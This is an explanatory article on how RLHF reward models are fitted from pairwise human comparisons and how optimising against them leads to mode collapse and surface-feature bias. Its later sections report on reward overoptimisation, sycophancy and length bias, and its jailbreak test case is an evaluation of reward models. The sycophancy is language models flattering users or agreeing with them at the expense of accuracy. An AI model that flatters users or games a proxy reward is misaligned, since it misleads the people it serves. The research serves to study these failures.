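# Reward models and mode collapse in reinforcement learning from human feedback

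## From human comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. ChatGPT was trained this way, and later assistants still go through much of the same process.

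Such assistants repeat themselves. Many people who ask one for a joke about coffee will get the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) show five separate requests all returning that joke. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for jokes using ten wordings and a new conversation for each request. Over 90% of the 1,008 jokes they got were among the same 25, and four (about a scarecrow, a tomato, a maths book and atoms) made up about half. Newer models still do something like this. *Persona Generators* (2026) found that jokes under ordinary prompting cluster around skeletons, atoms and a snail that walks into a car dealership.

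Each of these answers is fine on its own, and the repetition shows only when many are compared. This raises the questions of what the reward model has learned to score highly as "a good joke" and why training against that score leaves so few jokes in the output. The repetition alone does not prove that RLHF is to blame. ChatGPT's 25 most frequent jokes were all already on the web, so a model with no feedback training might produce them often too. Telling the causes apart requires knowing what each stage of training does.

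### A model is a distribution over responses

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for a response made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

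So for each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and each request samples one of them. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a situation. The language model is a policy, written $\pi$, that assigns probabilities to the next token (the action) given the text so far (the situation).

Probabilities sum to one, so training can only make one response more likely by making others less likely. In the coffee case, nearly all the probability has ended up on a single $y$.

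### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and training raises the probability of the token that actually followed. This makes the model good at imitating text in general, which is not the same as being a good assistant. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this gap an objective mismatch. One of its examples is humour, because it is very hard to write down what makes an answer funny in a form that a computer could optimise.

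Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes part of the gap by training the model to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors wrote the examples, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using around 13,000 prompts. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that this kind of training doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym, and that it teaches the model to imitate poor examples as well as good ones.

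Next, labellers compare responses rather than scoring them, because Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggle to give consistent marks on an absolute scale. Ouyang and colleagues showed InstructGPT's labellers between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 preference pairs, each with two responses and a label for the better one. The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

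The reward model then learns to predict these labels. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, but a layer that outputs a single number replaces the final layer, which produces token probabilities. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's, on the assumption (the Bradley-Terry model) that the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one response. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6%.

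This score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the *true reward*, which is the quality that people want but nobody can measure directly. The proxy takes very little computation. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million sampled responses with at most about 60,000 human labels, so nearly all the scores that shaped the policy were for responses that no person had judged.

### The objective

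In the last stage the SFT model becomes the policy under training. Developers also keep a frozen copy of it, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy answers prompts, the reward model $r$ scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

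In words: the average score of the policy's responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation of the reward. KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

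Suppose only two coffee jokes exist, A and B, and the reference model gives each half the time. If the policy gives A 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$ nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If the policy always gives A, the divergence is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, the maximum in this example because the probability of B is already zero.

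Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.8, a small difference between two decent jokes. The objective then ranks three possible policies as follows.

| Share of A / B | Average reward | KL | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.943 | 0.976 |
| 100% / 0% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |

The mixed policy is the best of the three at the larger $\beta$, but always telling joke A is best at the smaller $\beta$, although joke B is nearly as good.

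The direction of the divergence also matters, because it penalizes adding unfamiliar responses much more than dropping familiar ones. Dropping a joke that the reference model gave half the time adds at most 0.69 to the divergence, while always giving a joke that it gave 1% of the time would make it $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$.

The designers of RLHF foresaw something like the coffee joke and included the penalty to protect variety. Stiennon and colleagues used it to deter the policy from "collapsing to a single mode" and to keep its responses close to the kind that the reward model had seen in training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise credit it with preventing mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on a few kinds of response. Whether the penalty can prevent this depends on $\beta$, the gaps between scores, and how varied the reference model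 was to begin with.

### Four ways to pursue the reward

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) was the standard algorithm in early RLHF. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it for simulated robots and video games. The policy generates responses, and a separate value model estimates the reward to expect at each point. PPO makes tokens more likely when the outcome was better than estimated and less likely when it was worse. It reuses each batch of responses for several updates, which risks changing the policy too much. To reduce this risk, PPO uses clipping, which removes the incentive to push the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one outside a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven robotics tasks, clipping gave an average normalised score of 0.82, against −0.39 with no limit. Clipping restrains each step relative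 to a recent version of the policy, while the KL penalty restrains the total distance from the reference model.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which drops the value model, usually a network about as large as the policy. GRPO instead draws a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments) and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the good answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the rest about −0.6 each. If every answer in a group scores the same, the rewards give no information about which to favour. The original version keeps a KL penalty but adds it directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

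*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does away with both the separate reward model and the sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, for the objective above, the quantity $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ can play the part of the reward, so developers can fit the policy to the preference pairs directly. With $s(y)$ for this stand-in reward, $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the loss on one pair is

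$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the change is larger for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the terms for the two responses, it can fall even when the preferred response loses probability, provided the rejected one loses more.

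*Best-of-N* draws $N$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. The policy's weights stay the same, but the selection changes the distribution of responses that users see. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence between the new distribution and the original as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 nats for 16 draws and about 10 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence for a comparable gain in reward, so equal divergences do not mean equal amounts of optimisation across methods.

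### From Atari to current recipes

The approach began outside language, with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and trained a reward function on the answers while the agent was still learning. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a behaviour whose reward is hard to write by hand.

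Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019. Five thousand comparisons were enough to train GPT-2 to continue a text in a cheerful or descriptive style. They used 60,000 comparisons to train it to summarise, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers liked these summaries, and the researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward reflected the labellers' shortcut as well as their standards.

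Stiennon and colleagues worked more closely with their labellers and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained by imitation. InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions in 2022. Labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

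Learned reward models have since become less common for tasks where a program can check the answer. A maths problem with a known solution or code with unit tests provides a *verifiable reward*, so there is no need to predict anyone's opinion. *DeepSeekMath* still used a learned reward model with GRPO in 2024. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), also a method for mathematical reasoning, takes its reward from a rule-based verifier and omits the KL penalty.

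Olmo 3, a model family with public weights and training data, is an example of how these methods are now combined. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes three training stages for its reasoning version: SFT on about 2.3 million synthetic reasoning traces, DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. None of these stages uses a separately trained reward model. The general assistant version goes through the same three stages with different data, and a GPT model, rather than a person, judged some of its preference pairs.

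Model judges of this kind replace human labellers but still produce preference data. They can also label from a rubric. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which people wrote only a text rubric, and a language model used it to label pairs for qualities such as harmlessness.

Learned rewards are still used for open-ended requests, since no unit test can check whether a joke is funny. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF to the lack of any universally good reward function for chatbots. He adds that learning from preferences still improves results in maths and coding, even now that verifiable rewards are a standard tool. Bias in the preference labels can reach the finished assistant even when a recipe like Olmo 3's skips the separate reward model, because DPO fits a reward to the same kind of pairs inside the policy.

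## How a single reward number is fitted to pairwise choices

DPO and a separate reward model both rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It turns the gap between two scores into the probability of preferring one response to the other:

$$\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

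The formula predicts an even split when two responses have equal scores, and an 88% preference for the higher-scoring response when the gap is 2. We can also use it to calculate the gap from people's choices. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

The logistic curve $\sigma$ is a convention. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) treat Bradley-Terry as one of a family of random utility models, which allow any rising curve that is symmetric between the two options. With the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one, the same 60% gives a gap of 0.25, so interpreting a reward gap requires knowing which curve converts it to a percentage.

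Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on one pair is the DPO loss with the reward model's score $r$ in place of DPO's stand-in reward:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w)}\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score the same, 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

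In one gradient step, the network scores both responses, and the update pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the wrong choice, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the preferred response already scores 2 higher, and 0.88 when it scores 2 lower.

Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 60 choose A. If the scores start equal, 60 labels push towards A and 40 towards B, each with strength 0.5, so A's score rises relative to B's. As the gap widens, each label for A pushes less and each label for B pushes more. The pushes balance at a gap of 0.41, where each label for A has strength 0.4 and each label for B has strength 0.6, since 60 × 0.4 equals 40 × 0.6.

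If all 100 had chosen A, no finite gap would minimize the loss, because a wider one would always lower it further. This matters in practice because datasets often hold only one label per pair, which is always unanimous. The gaps stay finite because one network scores all the pairs, including similar ones with opposite labels, and because developers stop training early. One pass through the data used to be the norm, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a second pass sometimes helps, and eight of their eighteen best reward models had one.

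### What comparisons leave undetermined

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every possible coffee joke changes no predicted choice, and the constant can be different for every prompt. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) concludes that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning from one prompt to another. For example, the scores do not show whether a joke that scores 3 is a better answer than a piece of tax advice that scores 1.

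Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not harm the policy, which only chooses among responses to that prompt. GRPO also removes the constant by subtracting the group mean. But constants that differ between prompts can mislead developers who average scores over different prompts or filter data by keeping every response above a fixed score.

Scale is a more serious matter. Multiply every reward by $c$, and the training objective becomes

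$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

The factor outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. When the two coffee jokes scored 1.0 and 0.8 and $\beta$ was 0.1, a policy that tells joke A 90% of the time did better than one that always tells it. Scores of 10 and 8 keep the same ranking, but a $\beta$ of 0.1 now has the effect that 0.01 would have with the original scores, so always telling joke A does better. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, make the general point that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies.

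In principle the Bradley-Terry model does settle the scale, since a gap of 0.2 predicts a 55% preference and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. The scale then depends on how much the labellers disagree. If a company hired more careful labellers and the split on some pair moved from 60% to 80%, the fitted gap would grow from 0.41 to 1.39. With $\beta$ unchanged, the policy would face more than three times the pressure on that pair, although the preferred answer is the same. (GRPO avoids part of this problem, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels $c$ from the advantages.)

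Comparisons can also leave it unclear why people preferred a response. If the preferred answers in a dataset are nearly always both more careful and longer, a reward for length fits the labels about as well as a reward for care, and collecting more pairs of the same kind won't separate the two. Proofs that a fitted reward approaches the true one assume that the data cover the relevant differences between responses. Language is very high-dimensional, and Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that high-dimensional settings rarely satisfy this assumption.

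### One number for many judges

A single score per response also can't represent some patterns of preference. Suppose three annotators rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair when the actual split is two to one.

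Pooling labels causes problems even when the preferences contain no cycle. The 60% preference for A over B might mean that every annotator finds the two nearly equal and would pick A six times out of ten, or that 60% of annotators would always choose A and 40% would always choose B. Both cases produce the same split of labels and the same fitted gap of 0.41. Asking the same annotators twice would distinguish them, but a dataset that pools everyone's labels anonymously can't. How much the 40% preference for B affects the trained model then depends on the optimisation, which uses only the gap.

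Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model *hidden context*. Examples are the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator was following, the day of the week, and error. They proved that Bradley-Terry fitting combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. They define an option's Borda count as the average probability that it wins a comparison against the other options. The fitted reward ranks options by Borda count, assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any option any score.

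An example with three answers shows how odd the result can be. Say 60% of annotators rank them A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most annotators rank A first, and A beats each of the others head-to-head, but B has the higher average win rate. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these percentages puts B about 0.3 above A, which predicts that 58% of people would prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A. Without C in the data, the fit would have put A ahead by 0.41. So the reward model's order for two answers can depend on a third answer that nobody ranks first.

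Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If those who prefer A pretended to rank B last, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

Whether the Borda count is a bad rule depends on the aim of pooling the labels, and one natural aim is the highest average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Reading about it takes most students a moment, but may determine whether a few can afford college. Mentioning the grant therefore gives the higher average benefit, but most comparisons favour leaving it out, because they don't record how much anyone cares. They proved that when there is hidden context, no method can reliably recover even the order of average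 benefits from comparisons alone.

They also show that if the hidden context is random noise of the same kind for every response, the fitted reward does rank responses by average benefit. Ordinary carelessness is therefore less of a worry than a disagreement among annotators that affects only some responses. Weighting preferences by their strength is also risky, since the people with the most extreme preferences might not be the ones a developer should cater to.

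The comparison with voting has limits too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relays Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model's possible responses are practically endless and the model producing them changes as the data come in. The theorem's assumption of uniformly random pairs is far from these conditions. It seems safer to read the Borda result as describing what the loss function favours than as predicting any particular reward model's scores.

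### Alternatives to a single score

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread marks a response that people judge by different standards. One pair is not enough to estimate the spread, because a small difference in means with a small spread gives the same 60% as a larger difference with a larger spread. The method has to work from the pattern over many pairs.

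They tested it on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and they trained the reward model without labels showing which standard applied to each pair. They then used the fitted ranges to compute the share of the variation in scores that the response itself explained. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness pairs alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs alone, and 0.53 for the two together, so the method detected the mixture.

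Another test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model fitted to the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A second version of the distributional model did so for 13% when each response was scored by the low end of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. Most of the improvement came from using the low end of the range, because the same model preferred the harmful response for 32% of the prompts when responses were scored by the mean.

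A general preference model doesn't use scores. It takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that people prefer the first, so it can represent a cycle. But there may then be no best response to train towards. The usual substitute is a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. For the three-way cycle, that policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. For the 60/40 example in the table, it always gives A, which corrects the Borda oddity but never gives the minority the response they prefer. Ranking also takes more computation, because 16 responses can require up to 120 comparisons instead of 16 scores.

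### A pretrained network with a new last layer

In principle the reward can be any function, but in practice it is a language model with a new last layer. In *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models on cultural norms, this layer computes the score from the network's internal state at the last token. The layer starts with random weights, and training adjusts both it and the rest of the network.

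Much of a reward model's ability to judge answers comes from the pretrained network it is built on. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* leaves that network unchanged and trains only a linear layer with a few thousand parameters, using automatically altered captions and images instead of human labels. On top of a 32-billion-parameter network, the layer beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on a benchmark for judging answers about images. For text, Malik and colleagues found that their reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that is strong at maths, judged maths answers better than ones built on Llama models ten times the size.

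A reward model can also inherit values from the language model it is built on. Christian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models using word lists from psychology. Those built on Meta's Llama models favoured language of "agency" (roughly, competence and achievement), while those built on Google's Gemma models favoured "communion" (roughly, warmth and connection to others). The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and the researchers traced it to the token probabilities of the original language models. This is evidence that a reward model reflects more than its annotators' preferences. Pretraining seems to determine the scores where the comparisons do not.

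The fit also depends on having enough training pairs similar to the responses that need scoring. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, using a large existing reward model as the true reward to label every pair, so that disagreement among annotators could not affect the result. A reward model trained on responses from a standard dataset correctly ordered 76% of pairs from that dataset but 59% of pairs written by the policy, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Training on the policy's own responses raised accuracy on the policy's pairs to 66% and lowered accuracy on the dataset to 63%.

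That accuracy was measured before reinforcement learning had changed the policy. As training continues, the policy's responses become less and less like those the annotators compared. The reward model still gives each response a score, but the score doesn't show that the model is extrapolating beyond its training data.

### How accurate current reward models are

Benchmarks for reward models measure how often the model gives the highest score to the known best response in a pair or small set. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts, mostly from real users. Most of its tests have one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

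Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average in the 2025 results, at 84.1%. It scored 98% on spotting off-topic answers and 97% on safety, but 78% on maths and 66% on checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model used as a judge, averaged 79.5% and did best on maths, with 90%.

RM-Bench, another widely used test, varies the style of right and wrong answers separately from their content. On its hard setting, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In the scores that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 82.6%, with 91.9% on the easy setting and 70.1% on the hard one. An earlier 27-billion-parameter model in the same series got 42% on the hard setting, worse than guessing. Larger models don't always score higher. A newer Skywork model with 0.6 billion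 parameters averages 74.4%, while Nvidia's model with 340 billion averages 69.5%.

A reward model that scores higher does not reliably produce a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores produced worse policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive link between accuracy and policy quality, but reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

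Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, investigated whether the tests were poorly designed. They measured how far the scores of 14 maths reward models diverged from real accuracy as best-of-N selected from up to 1,024 responses, with the true reward being whether the answer was right. Then they checked which of 16 test designs predicted this divergence. The maths portion of RewardBench explained at most 3% of the differences between reward models. Its correct solutions were written by people and averaged 219 tokens, while machine-written ones averaged 407, so a reward model could tell the two groups apart without following the maths. A test that compared three correct solutions with three incorrect ones, all from a variety of models, explained 84% to 94% of the differences.

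RewardBench 2 has some of the features that Kim and colleagues recommend, including several rejected responses per prompt and a range of source models. Its scores predict best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per prompt on a set of standard tests, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the responses it chose.

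When Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO using 17 reward models, however, those scoring anywhere from 50% to 69% on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality, close to what DPO achieved with the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies because they were built on a different model from the policy or had learned from different prompts. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), Gehrmann argues that a reward model reflects what one organisation wants from one application, which makes it doubtful that a general ranking is useful at all.

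### Why accuracy is not enough

Best-of-N uses only the order in which the reward model ranks the responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for it. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores. If all the responses that the policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

Razin and colleagues measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to responses drawn from the current policy. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such responses. Multiplying all rewards by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, so they first put the reward models on a common scale. Variance then measures how well a reward model separates the responses the policy produces. A reward model could score every joke far above gibberish and still have low variance if the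 policy never writes gibberish and all its jokes score about the same.

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward across the policy's responses, raised to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow to learn from, while a very inaccurate one can be fast if it scores one good response far above all others. The proof for inaccurate models uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response, so the paper also includes experiments on ordinary language models.

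The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several rewards, including the true reward and a version of it with the same ranking but smaller gaps.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66% |
| Learned from a half-and-half mixture | 0.56 | 64% |
| Learned from other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% |
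| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True reward with gaps reduced | 0.11 | 100% |

The version with reduced gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the correlation with improvement in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 for a measure that combined variance with accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them deliberately extreme, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general. The learned rewards lost their early advantage with longer training, as their gains levelled off sooner and the true reward could start to fall.

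Variance without accuracy is no use either. Among four public reward models Razin and colleagues tried on several policies, the least accurate had the highest variance. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but no matching rise in the true reward. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy, which a single leaderboard can't capture. This is consistent with the trouble Malik and colleagues had with mismatched models.

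A reward model can also separate answers that it should score about equally. If it scores coffee joke A well above an equally good joke B, the policy gets a strong training signal but learns only to stop telling B. RewardBench 2 tests for this with requests that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong must be larger than the spread among the right answers. The model with the best overall average scored 81% on this test, and some smaller models from the same series scored about 67%.

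## Whether reward models measure quality or surface features

A gap between two scores helps the policy only if it reflects a difference in quality. One joke about coffee may score above another because it is funnier, or because it is longer, has an emoji, or opens by praising the request. Length, formatting and tone are surface features, which a writer can change without changing the substance of an answer. Readers care about some of these features, so rewarding them isn't necessarily a mistake.

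### When a surface feature is spurious

Lamparth and colleagues define exactly which features a reward ought to ignore. Start with a list of measurable features of a response, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as its length, its confidence and the number of points it covers, and let $R$ be the true reward. A feature $\phi_i$ is *spurious* if leaving it out makes no difference to the expected reward:

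$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\big]$$

In words: once the prompt and all the other features are fixed, $\phi_i$ gives no further information about quality.

Suppose someone asks which documents a passport application needs, and an answer's quality depends only on how many of the four required documents it names. Longer answers tend to name more of them, so length correlates with quality. But among answers that name all four, extra length doesn't improve quality. Length is therefore spurious if the list of features includes the number of documents named. If the list includes only length and tone, length is a clue to how complete the answer is, so it is relevant under the definition.

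Whether a feature is spurious depends on which other features are considered and which responses are being judged. Lamparth and colleagues treat length as partly informative because longer answers are often more comprehensive. Formatting can matter more directly, as when numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow.

Nobody can observe the true reward, so researchers can't apply the definition directly. They usually approximate it by changing one feature of a response, keeping the others fixed, and asking people which version is better.

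### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that reward models score only surface features, such as length, layout and agreeableness, and match people's judgements only because good answers often have those features. The weak claim is that reward models do measure quality but give surface features too much weight.

The best evidence that reward models measure surface features rather than quality comes from *A Long Way to Go* (2023). Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained policies with a reward that depended only on length, and got most of the improvement that RLHF with a learned reward model had produced. This might reflect the evaluation as much as the reward model, because both people and language models acting as judges tend to pick the longer of two answers.

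Evaluators then began to correct for length. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, the correction changed the ranking of models substantially. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an estimate of how far length alone can go: a language model told to favour the longer answer matched 57.1% of the votes on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of those in PRISM, another set of human preferences. That is better than guessing, but well short of the roughly 70% that InstructGPT's reward models managed with their own labellers. (The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough.)

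Early work on sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, examined human preferences as well as models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which answer people had preferred, and that a reward model sometimes scored a sycophantic answer above a truthful one. In ordinary preference data, though, features vary together. An answer that agrees with the user may also be warmer, shorter or better written, so the correlation doesn't show which of these features led people to choose it.

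### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, edited answers to change one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to increase the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites because comparing the first rewrite with the original answer would have mixed the effect of the feature with the other changes GPT-4o makes when it rewrites a text.

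Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. Four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference pairs, scored the same answers.

| Feature increased | Reward models scored that version higher | People preferred that version |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
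| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was about 13% for structure and over 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is no better than chance. Part of this is ordinary human disagreement. Based on the reported agreement rates, a single annotator differed from the majority about 22% of the time, even though that annotator's own vote helped decide the majority. On length, all three annotators agreed on only about one pair in six. The difference between the two columns is therefore better evidence than the disagreement on individual pairs. With about 90 usable pairs per feature, the 26-point gap on length is too large to be chance.

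The jargon result is an odd example of bias, because the reward models chose the jargon-heavy version slightly less than half the time, showing almost no preference, while people clearly disliked it. By Lamparth and colleagues' definition, jargon isn't spurious here, because people's judgement of an answer depends on it. The reward models' error was in how they weighted it. The same is true of padding, except that there the reward models' preference was the opposite of people's.

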